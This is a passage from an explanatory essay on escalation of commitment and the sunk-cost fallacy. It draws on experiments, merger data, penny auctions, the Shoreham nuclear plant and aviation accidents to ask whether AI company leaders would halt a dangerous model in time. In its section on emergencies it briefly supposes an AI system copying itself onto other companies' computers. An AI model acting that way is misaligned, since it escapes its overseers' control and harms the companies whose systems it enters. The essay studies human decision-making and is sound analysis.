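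- Continue: 0.16 × 100^0.88 − 0.84 × 2.25 × 20^0.88 = 9.2 − 26.4 = −17.2

The manager would now stop. The money and the probabilities are the same in both cases, and only the reference point has changed.

The escalation in the first comparison comes entirely from the exponent. People often attribute this kind of escalation to loss aversion, the tendency for losses to hurt more than gains please, but the 2.25 multiplies both options and so does not affect which one the manager prefers. In the second comparison, loss aversion discourages continuing and can even make someone stop too early. If the chance of recovery were 30%, continuing would be worth $16 million on average, but a manager counting from today would still turn it down.

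In this simple form, loss framing has little effect. Judged by average results alone, continuing is worthwhile if the chance of recovery is above 16.7%. A manager who measures gains and losses from before the investment would continue at anything above 14.8%, so the framing changes the decision only between those two figures. The full theory allows for more escalation because it also includes people's tendency to give small probabilities too much weight. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of that tendency, the manager would continue even if the chance of recovery were only about 5%.

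A larger past loss does not necessarily increase the temptation to continue. Suppose the company had already lost $1 billion, but continuing still offered a 16% chance of gaining $100 million and an 84% chance of losing another $20 million. Neither result would change a billion-dollar loss much, so the temptation to gamble almost disappears. A manager who gave small probabilities no extra weight would now stop, even if they counted losses from before the investment. This matters for AI because companies have spent so much on it. On this account, a large investment is most dangerous when a single bet, such as the release of one new model, might win all of it back.

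Loss framing alone cannot explain Staw's result, because students who had chosen the division and students who had inherited it read about the same losses at the same company. An explanation based on loss framing would also have to assume that making the choice affects the reference point. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, tried to separate these influences using the standard methods of experimental economics. They varied whether participants had made the first investment, whether the news about it was good or bad, and whether the news came with a financial gain or loss. Participants' reactions to bad news depended both on whether it involved a financial loss and on whether they had been responsible for the investment. This suggests that neither self-justification nor loss framing fully explains escalation.

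People do not always measure gains and losses from their position before the investment. Negrini and colleagues' participants, who were more willing to stop after investing more, behaved as if they measured from their current position. We can use loss framing to predict escalation only if we know which reference point a person is using, and that is hard to establish in advance for the head of an AI company.

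### Reputation and private information

Escalation can be bad for a company and still make sense for the manager. In a 1989 model by the accounting researchers Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut, a manager chooses a project and later learns, privately, that it will do badly. Abandoning it would benefit the company but would also reveal that she had judged poorly, and employers would then value her less. She continues the project to protect her future career, although it looks as if past spending has swayed her.

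Suppose a board knows that half of all managers are skilled. Skilled managers choose a bad project 20% of the time and unskilled managers 60% of the time. If a manager abandons her project, the board learns that it was bad. Out of 100 managers, 10 skilled and 30 unskilled ones would have bad projects, so the board's estimate of the chance that she is skilled falls from 50% to 25%. If every manager with a bad project keeps quiet and continues, the board learns nothing from seeing a manager continue, and its estimate stays at 50%. A manager with a bad project may therefore prefer to wait, especially if she expects to change jobs before the failure becomes obvious.

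Her incentive depends on having information that the board lacks. If the board could see that the project was bad, its estimate would fall to 25% whether she stopped or not, so she would gain nothing by continuing. Paul Harrison and Adrian Harrell tested this reasoning in a 1993 experiment. Participants were more inclined to continue an unprofitable project when they had both private information about it and a personal incentive to keep it going. Self-justification does not explain this, since a person protecting her self-image has the same reason to continue whatever her employer knows.

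Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar motive. A manager whose future depends on avoiding bad decisions may support a project until it succeeds, to keep a failure off her record. The head of an AI company could be in the same position if the first signs of danger came from internal tests that her directors and investors had not seen.

Making the tests public would remove that incentive but could create another. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* describes an experiment in which people persisted more when they believed a partner could see their decisions. The researchers had not predicted this result, so it needs further testing, but they suggest that people may persist partly for the sake of their reputation. In other experiments, observers entrusted 29% more money to decision-makers who had escalated their commitment than to those who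 had not. Someone known for persisting may seem reliable even when the project is poor.

In *When it comes to decisions, breaking up is hard to do*, Sleesman summarises a study of chief executives who persisted with failing strategies. Their managers were afraid to disagree with them openly, and outside analysts praised their leadership as bold and decisive. An executive in that position might hear little criticism until the failure was too large to hide. Sleesman also describes entrepreneurs who persist because they see the business as part of who they are, which is closer to self-justification than to concern for reputation. The founder of an AI company could easily have both motives.

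An executive's concern for her reputation can delay a halt or speed it up, depending on what her audience values. She has a reason to continue if investors admire persistence, but a reason to stop early if they would blame her more for ignoring a warning than for having built the system.

### When the bad news is unclear

Michael Bowen objected in 1987 that many supposed cases of escalation are not errors. According to Bowen and Radzicki (1991), in *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior*, the usual view is that escalation is an overcommitment that simple economic rules cannot explain. Bowen argues instead that people in these situations often face a dilemma in which the feedback is ambiguous and investing a little more may be a reasonable way to find out whether the project can succeed.

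Suppose a company thinks a project has a 60% chance of being sound, and the project then has a bad year. If 40% of sound projects and 60% of unsound ones have such years, the chance that this one is sound falls only to 50%. If 10% of sound projects and 90% of unsound ones have them, it falls to about 14%. An experimenter could describe both cases as "negative feedback", but the company has much better grounds for continuing in the first.

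Hantula and DeNicolis Bragger (1999) tested this idea by having people repeatedly decide how much to spend on marketing a software product. In the first phase, some participants received clear feedback and others ambiguous feedback. In the second, everyone received bad news. Only those who had become used to ambiguous feedback escalated their spending. Both groups had made their own earlier decisions, so self-justification alone would not predict the difference.

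Armstrong and colleagues varied something similar by describing the results of an advertising decision as covering either five years or five quarters. Bad results over five quarters are less conclusive, because the advertising may not have had time to work. With the shorter period, participants gave slightly more to their original division after bad results than after good ones, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The difference went the other way when the decision was about product design. These experiments were large enough to rule out a big effect of timing on the advertising decisions, but not a small one.

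Bowen's objection matters for AI because warnings about a model are likely to be ambiguous, at least at first. A company that carried on after one worrying test might doubt that the test meant much. How much doubt is needed to justify continuing depends on what happens if the doubt is mistaken. It could be reasonable to market a software product for another year despite a 50% chance that it will fail, but very unreasonable to keep running an AI system despite a 50% chance that it is about to cause a catastrophe. An executive who had learned to wait for clear evidence in ordinary business could therefore wait too long in an emergency, even without any attachment to what the company had spent.

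### What the pooled research adds

*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of the possible causes of escalation that also compares the theories behind them. Jackson and colleagues report that it covered more than 160 studies. It found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money, time or other resources.

This agrees with the average that Roth and colleagues found. Several theories predict that past spending and escalation go together, so the result does not settle why they do. Someone who has spent more has a larger decision to justify. She may also have a larger loss to win back, a more embarrassing mistake to reveal, or a project closer to completion.

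Experiments that vary one influence at a time are better at distinguishing the theories, though most have tested only one or two theories. The results so far suggest that several motives are involved and that their importance depends on the situation. For example, a founder with private information about a failing product and a salary that depends on its success has reasons to continue that the students in Staw's experiment did not have.

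### A leader who did not make the investment

The explanations differ most usefully in what they imply about a leader who takes over someone else's project. If the new leader and the original one had the same evidence about a dangerous AI system, and the same future costs and benefits, the theories would predict the following:

| Explanation | Would the new leader halt sooner? |
|---|---|
| Self-justification | Yes, because the new leader has no earlier decision to defend |
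| Preference for the project | Only if the new leader believes in it less than the original leader did |
| Loss framing | Probably, if the new leader counts from the day of taking over; not if the new leader counts from before the investment |
| Reputation | Yes, if others blame the original leader for the failure |
| Ambiguous evidence | No, because both leaders have the same reasons for doubt |

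A new leader is often less of an outsider than the table suggests. A deputy who helped to plan an AI model, argued for it in meetings and then became head of the company may have as much to justify as the founder. The board may have picked her because she believed in the project. Evidence from Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggests that she would then be about as likely to persist as someone who had started it.

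Some people also respond to what others have invested. Białek and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Christopher Olivola, in which people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake if someone else had put time, effort and money into it. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* also reports that people persisted more after a partner had invested effort in a task. *Vicarious Entrapment* (Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2009) questions the common advice to hand later decisions to a second person, because one person's sunk costs can lead another to escalate. The advice may still help in some circumstances, since *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon) found conditional support for it in a working organisation.

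These distinctions apply to governments as well as company heads. Officials deciding whether to order a halt would mostly be dealing with money private investors had spent. Self-justification gives them little reason to protect that investment unless they had publicly championed it or put public money into it. A minister who had promised that AI would transform the economy might be as reluctant to reverse course as a founder, while one who took office after the promises might find it easier to stop. Both would still have to consider the future income and services the country would lose in a halt.

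## Field evidence from companies, sport and public projects

Records of real decisions should be a better guide to how executives behave than experiments in which students spend imaginary money, but the records are hard to interpret. People who spend more on something usually have a reason to. A company that pays $500 million for a competitor probably expects more from it than a company that pays $50 million. If the first company also keeps its purchase longer, that may be due entirely to its higher expectations, not to sunk costs.

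Even random prices do not fully solve the problem. If a gym tossed a coin to decide whether to offer each passer-by membership for $20 or $60 a month, almost anyone with a mild interest would join for $20, but only keen people would join for $60. The $60 members would go more often, even if none of them thought about the fee. A clean test needs a price that changes after people have decided to buy, which is why Arkes and Blumer's surprise discounts at the theatre were useful.

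*Sunk Cost Fallacy in Driving the World's Costliest Cars* (Ho, Png and Reza, 2017) reports that later experiments with surprise discounts have given mixed results. Diners at an all-you-can-eat pizza restaurant ate less if they had received a discount, as the sunk-cost effect predicts. But the price that Zambian households paid for a chemical to treat their drinking water did not affect how they used it, and in Kenya there was no clear relation between what people paid for insecticide-treated bed nets and whether they used them. Perhaps past spending matters less when people have a stronger reason to use what they bought, as they do with clean water compared with another slice of pizza.

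### Acquisitions that became more expensive after signing

The best evidence about company heads comes from mergers. When one company buys another with its own shares, the contract often fixes the number of shares but not their dollar value. The deal then takes more than three months to close, on average. If the stock market rises in the meantime, the buyer pays more in dollars than it expected, for reasons unrelated to the business it is buying.

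Guenzel (2025), in *In Too Deep*, used these accidents to test whether companies hold on longer to businesses that cost them more. He collected 279 acquisitions by US public companies that later sold the business they had bought, and matched them with similar acquisitions that the buyers kept. The median price was $99 million. He measured each change in cost as a share of the buyer's own market value:

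change in cost = market movement × fraction of the price paid in shares × (price of the deal ÷ market value of the buyer)

Suppose a company worth $1 billion agrees to buy a business for $150 million, entirely in shares. If the market then rises by 8.5% more than expected, and the buyer's shares rise with it, the cost goes up by 8.5% of $150 million. That is about $13 million, or 1.3% of the buyer's market value. Guenzel left out movements specific to the buyer's shares, because these could reflect what investors thought of the merger.

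A rise of this size lowered by 8 to 9% the rate at which companies later sold the acquired business. If owners would normally have sold 100 of 1,000 such businesses in a year, they would sell 91 or 92 instead. Current conditions had a much bigger effect. The rate of sales rose by almost 50% when the acquired business's industry was in financial distress.

A rising stock market might also have improved the prospects of the acquired businesses, which would be a good reason to keep them. Guenzel checked this by looking at market movements just after deals closed, and at movements for other deals that a rising market did not make more expensive because their price was fixed in dollars. Neither predicted whether buyers later sold the businesses. Executives seem to have reacted to the dollar price, which is odd. A company that pays with a fixed number of shares gives up the same fraction of itself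 whatever the market does, so it is debatable whether a rising market makes it pay more.

The strength of the reaction varied between companies:

| Buyer | Fall in the rate of sale after a typical cost increase |
|---|---|
| Chief executive who made the acquisition still in office | 13% |
| New chief executive | 7% |
| Not short of money | 13% |
| Short of money | 6% |
| Smallest quarter of buyers, original chief executive | 16% |
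| Largest quarter of buyers, original chief executive | 8% |

Some of these groups are small, so the exact figures are uncertain. A company that is short of money may have to sell a failing business even if its chief executive wants to keep it. Guenzel treats a company's size as a rough sign of its chief executive's ability, because larger companies tend to attract better executives. Leaders of the biggest technology companies should therefore be less prone to the sunk-cost effect than most, but they can also afford to keep a bad project going. The effect was no stronger among young chief executives, who have longer careers to protect, which is some evidence against reputation as the main cause.

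Guenzel also estimated that when an acquisition had become more expensive, the extra cost delayed its sale by 87 days on average (median 38). During the delay, buyers' shares did 3.9% worse on average than those of other companies in their industry, though the poor results may have prompted the sale. Companies that sold an acquired business had typically owned it for more than three years, so the delay was short by comparison.

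### Cars and penny auctions

Consumers also seem to respond to large sunk costs. Singapore limits traffic by making buyers of new cars pay a registration fee and bid for a ten-year certificate. Owners can reclaim part of both if they take the car off the road early, but they lose a quarter of the fee and a fifth of the certificate's price as soon as they buy. For the 8,264 cars Ho and colleagues studied, this loss averaged about S$17,000 on a car costing S$177,000. It varied a lot from year to year, partly because the government changed the number of certificates on offer.

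People who pay more for a car may simply plan to drive more, so Ho and colleagues looked at how the use of each car changed as it aged. Owners who want to get their money's worth should drive a lot at first and then ease off, and those who lost more at the start should ease off faster. Someone who bought an expensive car for a long commute would have no such reason to ease off. The odometer readings fitted the sunk-cost pattern, and the researchers estimate that about S$13,000 in extra sunk costs led owners to drive 86 kilometres more a month, or 5.6%, during the first four years.

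A 10% increase in sunk costs raised driving by only about 0.5%, a small response to a large sum. The estimate also depends on the researchers' model of how the urge to use the car fades. When they simply compared owners, those with larger sunk costs appeared to drive new cars more, but the difference was too imprecise to rule out chance. Data from Hong Kong, where cars are also expensive, gave similar results.

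The effect looks much larger in penny auctions, an online format in which people pay for every bid. *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* (Augenblick, 2016) studied the company Swoopo, where each bid cost a nonrefundable 75 cents. Each bid made the bidder the leader and added a little time to a countdown clock. When the clock ran out, the leader could buy the item at a price that started at zero and, in most auctions, rose by 15 cents with each bid.

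Someone who has already spent $60 on bids faces the same choice as someone who has just arrived, which is whether to pay 75 cents for a chance of winning. If the prize is worth $100 more than its price in the auction, a bid is worthwhile when that chance is at least 0.75%. People bid far more than this rule justifies. Across 166,000 auctions, Swoopo took in an average of 51% more than the items were worth and made about $26 million, although it lost money on slightly more than half of the auctions.

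In most of the auctions, early bids were roughly as good a deal as theory predicts, and the returns then got steadily worse. In auctions that lasted long enough, people paid 75 cents for a chance worth 18 to 24 cents. If they overpaid because they enjoyed gambling, they should have done so from the start. The chance of leaving after the next bid was more than 10% for people who had placed only a few bids and below 1% for those who had placed hundreds.

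Part of that difference must arise because only stubborn people place hundreds of bids. Augenblick therefore used 13 million bids to compare the same person's behaviour at different times, and found that doubling what someone had spent in an auction lowered their chance of leaving by about two percentage points. He acknowledges that this is not conclusive, because someone who wanted a camera more on one evening than on another would both spend more and stay longer that evening. Gonçalves and Fonseca (2016), in *Learning through simultaneous play*, also found that bidders became less likely to drop out as they placed more bids.

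The effect shrank very slowly with experience and came close to zero only among people who had placed between 30,000 and 60,000 bids. Bidders also treated the losses from each auction separately, and their recent spending in other auctions hardly influenced them. If company heads think the same way, it may matter whether they regard an AI model and the data centers that run it as one project or several.

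### Draft order in professional basketball

In basketball, unlike in most businesses, anyone can see how well each employee performs. IZA's *Basketball coaches are neoclassical* explains how National Basketball Association (NBA) teams recruit young players through a draft, taking turns in a set order to choose from a common pool. Teams that choose early have the best chance of getting the most skilled player, so a team gives up something valuable when it uses an early choice. After a few seasons, a coach can judge the player by his results and no longer needs to know when the team chose him.

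Staw and Hoang (1995), in *Sunk Costs in the NBA*, used a player's draft position to measure what his team had spent on him. They found that teams gave early picks more playing time and kept them longer, even after controlling for performance. Camerer and Weber (1999) re-examined this work in *The econometrics and behavioral economics of escalation of commitment* and also found signs of escalation.

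A more innocent explanation, which Guenzel considers hard to rule out, is that coaches started with a high opinion of the early choices and revised it gradually. If scouts ranked a player third in the country and he then has a poor season, it is reasonable to give him more chances than someone they ranked fortieth, because his place in the draft is evidence of his ability as well as of what the team gave up to get him.

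Leeds, Leeds and Motomura (2013), in *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?*, tried to separate the two by comparing players picked just before and just after the end of the draft's first round. These players are probably about equally good, but teams commit more money to first-round picks. If sunk costs matter, playing time should drop suddenly between the rounds. Leeds and colleagues found little or no drop there, or after the earliest picks, whose order depends partly on a lottery. Their method would miss an effect that grew gradually from one pick to the next, but their findings cast doubt on the earlier results.

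A later study used salaries, on the grounds that people forget a player's draft position while his pay stays relevant every season. According to the University of Guelph's *Highly Paid NBA Players Often Get More Court Time Than Deserved* (2019), the better paid of two equally good players got slightly more playing time. One of the researchers suspected that teams did not want to look wasteful by benching their most expensive players. These players may also have strengths that the usual statistics miss. Together, the basketball studies suggest that the effect is small, if it exists.

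### When the person responsible leaves

Bank loans are useful for studying the influence of personal responsibility because a bank must eventually admit that a borrower will not repay. It first sets money aside for the expected loss (a provision) and later writes the loan off. In *Escalation at the credit window*, Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997) followed 132 California banks for nine years. When senior managers left, their banks tended to make larger provisions and write off more bad loans. Provisions and write-offs did not predict which managers would leave, so the banks were unlikely to be just dismissing people over losses they had already admitted.

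A bank's board might still replace its chief executive because it wants someone to clean up the loans. Sarkar's *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* avoids this problem by studying Indian banks whose chief executives left only when they reached retirement age. Their successors also increased provisions, and they reduced lending. The banks' share prices then fell. Investors may have been learning of losses that the previous chief executive had kept quiet about, or may have thought the new one was cutting too much.

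In 1995 Michael Weisbach found that companies were more likely to sell an acquired business once the chief executive who had bought it was gone. Jin and Scherbina reported in 2011 that mutual fund managers were less reluctant to sell losing investments if they had inherited them from a previous manager.

These studies show that newcomers tend to cut losses sooner, but not that their predecessors were wrong to wait. New managers have a selfish reason to act quickly. Any loss they report in their first few months will count against the previous manager and make their own later results look better. They may also disagree with their predecessor about which projects are promising, as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' work on preferences would suggest.

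Guenzel's comparison of old and new chief executives deals with the second possibility. The changes in cost came after the chief executives had chosen their acquisitions, so those who ended up paying more had no reason to like their purchases better than the others did. Even so, the extra cost reduced sales of the acquired businesses by 13% while the original chief executive was in charge and by 7% under a new one, though the second figure is barely distinguishable from zero. This suggests that the cost of a purchase has a stronger effect on the person who made it, which is some of the better evidence for self-justification outside the laboratory.

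### The Shoreham nuclear plant

In April 1966 the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO), an electricity supplier near New York City, announced that it would build a nuclear power plant at Shoreham. News 12's *Power of the People* gives the initial budget as roughly $65 million. *Organizational Escalation and Exit* (Ross and Staw, 1993) puts it at $75 million and describes how the cost grew over the next 23 years to more than $5 billion for a plant that never opened. Consumer prices nearly quadrupled in that time, so inflation explains little of the increase.

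The company had good reasons to begin. Patrick Halpin, a former head of the county government, told News 12 that people at the time saw nuclear power as the future. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC (1983), recorded that LILCO first planned a 540-megawatt plant but had enlarged the design to 820 megawatts by April 1973, when it received permission to build. According to LIPA's *Shoreham Nuclear Plant Construction Completed*, construction ended in 1984 after many delays, and the final cost was nearly $5.5 billion.

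A project can run far over budget without anyone caring about sunk costs. Suppose a plant will be worth $1 billion when it opens, and at every annual review the engineers believe that another $600 million will finish it. Each time, continuing looks $400 million better than stopping. If the company spends that $600 million each year and the plant is still unfinished after seven years, it will have spent $4.2 billion on a $1 billion plant. Its mistake is to keep trusting the forecasts. Managers who paid more attention to past spending might have noticed how wrong the earlier forecasts were and stopped sooner.

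The sociologists Clarke and Perrow argue that planning at Shoreham was unrealistic. They say organisations use plans to justify complicated systems to themselves and to others, even when they have little or no experience to base the plans on. Such a plan can make a project look under control and so remove a reason to reconsider it.

LILCO also had reason to think it could get its money back. As a regulated utility, it could ask New York State's Public Service Commission to let it recover the cost of building the plant through customers' bills. For a company in that position, money already spent is not entirely sunk. In June 1985 the commission ruled that LILCO had mismanaged construction and must bear $1.35 billion of the cost itself. The Christian Science Monitor's *$1.35 billion penalty sends jolt through nuclear-power industry* called the penalty unprecedented. Because the company had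 already finished building, the penalty came too late to make it manage construction more carefully.

By then other people had an interest in the plant. LILCO commissioned a report from the Hudson Institute, a think tank, on what would happen if Shoreham failed to open. *The Hudson Institute Report on Shoreham*, a critique by Union Associates, consultants who worked with labour unions, disputed the institute's figures on property taxes and jobs. Some supporters persisted even after LILCO gave up on the plant. In 1990 the Shoreham-Wading River Central School District and Scientists and Engineers for Secure Energy were still petitioning the NRC over the staffing levels LILCO had promised in its operating licence.

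Ross and Staw take the case as support for a model in which the causes of escalation change over time. Expected profits matter most at the beginning. When bad news arrives, managers' wish to justify themselves and save face becomes more important. Later, the project becomes so much a part of the organisation and its politics that it can continue even if its leaders have lost enthusiasm. If AI follows this course, the attitudes of company heads may matter less as suppliers, investors and local governments come to depend on data centers.

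The plant's opponents were also powerful. The state had created a public body, the Long Island Power Authority, that could acquire LILCO's shares or assets and close the plant. In May 1988, under threat of a state takeover, the company agreed to give up Shoreham for $1, according to the Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening*. LILCO would pay more than $400 million to decommission the plant. In return, the state guaranteed it 5% rate increases in each of the next three years and let it remain a private company. LILCO's shareholders later approved a deal with the governor, according to the Long Island Press.

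An audit by the New York State Comptroller cites LILCO's figures of $5.6 billion for construction and $965 million for decommissioning, closure and property costs. The agreement made stopping less damaging to the company and continuing more dangerous, without requiring its managers to stop caring about the billions they had spent.

LILCO may have been right to want to open the Shoreham plant in 1988. It had already paid to finish the plant, so the decision depended on whether the electricity would be worth the running costs and the risk of an accident. A company that ignored sunk costs might have made the same choice. Shoreham is therefore better evidence that large projects acquire many defenders than that past spending distorted anyone's judgment.

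### Famous failures and ordinary decisions

People write about projects like Shoreham because they went wrong. If 100 companies carried on with troubled projects, and 70 of the projects recovered and 30 failed, carrying on would look foolish every time to a historian who studied only the failures. Judging whether carrying on is a good policy requires studying the 70 successes as well, and estimating what would have happened to projects that other companies cancelled.

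Early withdrawals are also easy to forget. The American Nuclear Society's *Showdown at Shoreham* describes an earlier plan by Consolidated Edison for a reactor at Ravenswood in New York City. Local people opposed it, and the company withdrew its application early in the licensing process and never ordered the plant. Utilities would look much less stubborn in a history of nuclear power that included every abandoned proposal than they do in the Shoreham case.

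*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* goes further and argues that the convincing examples of sunk-cost bias mostly involve organisations, and that causes such as competition probably explain them better than psychology does. This is a fair criticism of the case studies but a weaker one of Guenzel's results. He compared companies by how much the market had happened to raise their costs, and it is hard to see why those with larger increases would have faced different competition. The chief executives he studied may still have been responding to how others, such as their boards, viewed sunk costs.

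Guenzel's study is also the best reason to think that the effect reaches experienced professionals. Chief executives with real money at stake reacted to costs they could not recover, whereas the few experiments with non-students that Roth and colleagues pooled had shown no sign of the effect in decisions about projects. There are hints of the same effect among venture capitalists. One venture capital manager told the researcher Isin Guler that his firm became less likely to stop funding a company as it put more money in. Guenzel found that venture capital firms tend to keep funding start-ups they have already backed, especially ones that eventually fail, though he treats this only as suggestive.

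The effect was modest for most companies in Guenzel's sample, but the changes in cost were also small, typically around 1% of the buyer's market value. An AI developer may have sunk a far larger share of its value into one project. If we extend Guenzel's estimate to an extra cost of 10% of market value, the rate at which buyers sell their acquisitions falls by nearly half. An increase that large is well beyond the changes he typically observed, and the effect could easily level off, as it seemed to among the theatre subscribers.

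It is also unclear how a delay in selling a subsidiary would compare with a delay in halting a dangerous AI system. An 8 to 9% lower rate of sale means waiting about 9% longer on average, which adds roughly three months to a decision that would otherwise take three years. If the delay is always proportional, it would add less than an hour to a ten-hour decision. But if executives need a few weeks to accept a large loss however urgent the decision is, the same reluctance could be disastrous in an emergency.

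## Escalation under danger and time pressure

The chief executives in Guenzel's study usually had years to decide whether to sell a business, and nobody was likely to die if they waited. In an emergency, waiting can lead to deaths as well as financial losses, and the people in charge may have only minutes or hours to decide. The evidence of danger may be ambiguous, such as a few odd test results, or unmistakable, such as an AI system copying itself onto other companies' computers.

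Danger gives people a much stronger reason to stop, but haste and fear may make it harder for them to notice that a plan has failed. We need evidence from people who have faced both danger and time pressure to test the second premise, that past spending makes leaders persist even under those conditions. Aviation provides some of the best evidence, because investigators reconstruct accidents in detail and radar shows what other pilots did in similar conditions. Research on war adds evidence about political leaders and losses that are harder to write off than money.

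### Pilots who keep to the plan

A plan-continuation error, a term used mostly in aviation, means keeping to the original plan after conditions have made it unsafe. Pilots call the habit "press-on-itis". The US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 accidents in which the crew's behaviour was a cause and found that poor tactical decisions contributed to 25 of them (Orasanu and Martin, 1998, *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*). About three-quarters of those decisions were plan-continuation errors, and most happened during approach and landing (Orasanu, Fischer and Davison, 2002, *Risk Perception*).

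In *The Limits of Expertise*, Dismukes, Berman and Loukopoulos (2006) studied 19 US airline accidents from 1991 to 2000 that investigators had blamed mainly on the crew. They asked why any crew in the same position, with only the information those pilots had, might have made the same mistakes. In at least nine of the accidents, the pilots seem to have been biased towards continuing with their plan (Berman and Dismukes, *Pressing the Approach*, Flight Safety Foundation, 2006).

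American Airlines Flight 1420, which crashed at Little Rock, Arkansas, in June 1999, shows how this can happen. Before starting their approach, the pilots saw lightning near the airport and found a thunderstorm on their radar, but could not know whether they would land before it arrived. Controllers then sent a series of messages about shifting winds, gusts, heavy rain and poor visibility. The crew changed runways, tried to approach by sight, switched to an instrument approach as the weather got worse, and landed. In the rush they had forgotten to arm the spoilers, panels on the wings that help a plane brake. The plane left the runway at high speed, and 11 people died, including the captain.

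No single message made it obvious that the storm had reached the airport. Suppose a crew would turn away at a 5% risk of crashing, but each new report raises the estimated risk by only half a percentage point. A crew that compares each report only with the previous one will never see a good reason to turn away, even after the risk has passed 5%. Gradual change can therefore keep people on a bad course even if they don't care about the effort they have already put in.

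Accident records, like histories of failed projects, leave out the cases that ended well. Orasanu and Martin acknowledge that they cannot know how often pilots continued in very similar conditions and landed safely. Estimating that rate requires records of ordinary flights.

### Thunderstorms at Dallas–Fort Worth

Rhoda and Pawlak (1999), in *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft in the Terminal Area*, collected records of this kind. They combined flight tracks with weather data for planes arriving in the Dallas–Fort Worth area during about 63 hours of storms in 1997. The planes met storm cells 1,952 times and flew through them in about two-thirds of cases. In heavy weather, pilots' choices depended greatly on how far they were from the airport:

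| Distance from the airport | Encounters with heavy weather | Flew through | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 25 km | 611 | 157 | 26% |
| Within 25 km | 297 | 266 | 90% |

Pilots far from the airport nearly always avoided intense storms and flew through weak ones. Near the airport, they flew through almost every storm, and Rhoda and Pawlak found no weather measure that predicted the pilots' decisions.

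The pilots' closeness to the airport explains their greater willingness to take the risk better than a reluctance to waste the effort already spent. On a 1,000-kilometre flight, a plane has covered 94% of the distance when it is 60 kilometres from the airport and 97.5% when it is 25 kilometres away. Such a small increase in past effort is unlikely to have made pilots more than three times as willing to fly through a storm. The distance still to go, however, falls by more than half. Closeness to the goal was also the better explanation in Garland and Conlon's experiments on unfinished projects.

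The choice also changes near an airport. Rhoda and Pawlak point out that pilots there have less room to go around a storm without losing their place in the landing queue, and that planes that detoured flew much farther. Crews are also busier, and their radar picks up more interference from the ground. Some of these are good reasons to continue and others make the danger harder to judge, but none involves sunk costs.

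Other pilots' choices mattered too. Planes that followed another aircraft along the same route within ten minutes flew through heavy weather 56% of the time, compared with 26% for planes with none ahead. The plane ahead getting through safely is useful evidence, but a thunderstorm can change quickly. If several AI companies faced the same warning, seeing the others carry on might likewise reassure each of them.

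Pilots who were running late also took more risks. More than 25 kilometres from the airport, planes over 15 minutes behind schedule flew through heavy weather in 14 of 36 cases (39%), compared with 31 of 175 (18%) for the others. The lost time is a sunk cost, but pilots also had a reason to avoid further delay, which could make passengers miss their connections. A better test of the effect of past effort would compare crews who were equally close to the airport and equally punctual but had been flying for different lengths of time, such as one hour and ten. Rhoda and Pawlak did not make this comparison, and fatigue could also affect its results because crews on longer flights would be more tired.

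### Landings that break the airline's own rules

Airlines set limits on how fast a plane may be flying and descending when it reaches a certain height on its way to the runway. If the plane is outside these limits, the approach is "unstable", and the crew is supposed to go around, which means climbing away and either trying again or diverting. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports that 3.5 to 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews continue to a landing in 95 to 97% of these. At the 4% rate, 400 of every 10,000 approaches would be unstable, and crews would go around in 12 to 20 of them.

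These crews have a rule for when to stop, and their own lives depend on the decision, yet they rarely obey the rule. Many of them may have been right to land, which would make this weaker evidence of escalation than it seems. Researchers who surveyed 2,340 pilots found that the pilots did not consider the limits realistic. Going around is also risky. Crews report that about one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous result, and Blajev and Curtis accept that pilots should go around only when landing would be more dangerous. But they also cite an estimate that going around could have prevented 83% of the accidents in which planes ran off the runway.

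The two findings are compatible, because nearly all unstable approaches can end safely even if most of the rare accidents were avoidable. But pilots learn from each safe landing that they can ignore the rule. Berman and Dismukes think that pilots who repeatedly ignore it without harm come to accept greater risks without realising it. In such cases people persist because of past success, regardless of what they have spent. The staff of an AI company could learn the same lesson by overriding safety warnings several times without harm.

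Caring about safety does not prevent these trade-offs. When Orasanu and colleagues asked airline pilots what came to mind when they thought about risk, 79% of the answers concerned physical safety. But the pilots said risks to the schedule, the airline's finances and their own careers came up more often in their decisions. People who spend most of their working lives balancing these smaller risks may be slow to recognise the rare occasion when they should ignore them.

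### Lives already lost

The losses already suffered in a war may include thousands of lives, and leaders often argue that stopping would mean the dead had died in vain. William Boettcher and Michael Cobb tested this argument on more than 1,300 Americans in September 2006, during the Iraq War. They asked people how many more casualties and how much more spending they would tolerate, according to NC State's *Lessons for Obama in Study of Bush Efforts to 'Frame' Iraq War* (2009). Some participants first read that the United States should finish the mission "to honor the dead and make sure they did not die in vain."

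The sentence made people who had supported the invasion more willing to accept further losses and those who had opposed it less willing. This resembles Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' finding that people persist with courses of action they initially favoured. However, Boettcher and Cobb varied whether people read an argument about the dead, not how many had died, so their experiment cannot show whether more deaths would have made people more determined to continue.

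John Paul Schott, Laura Scherer and Alan Lambert ran two experiments with about 85 students each, the first about Iraq in 2007 and the second about Afghanistan in 2009. Half the students first answered questions about sunk costs, such as whether to finish an expensive but unappealing lobster dinner, to put them in what the researchers call a "don't waste" frame of mind. The researchers then randomly assigned students to read about either military casualties or the weather (Scientific American, *How a War Protest Can Increase Support for the War*). Among students who read about casualties, those who had first answered the sunk-cost questions supported the war more than those who had not (Washington University in St. Louis, *Death tolls spur pro-war stance, study finds*, 2011).

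Each experiment divided students among four combinations of tasks, with only about 21 students per group. The result also depended on prompting people to think about waste beforehand. This suggests that reminders of past sacrifice can strengthen support for continuing when people already worry about wasting that sacrifice, a much narrower claim than saying that casualties generally make people want to fight on.

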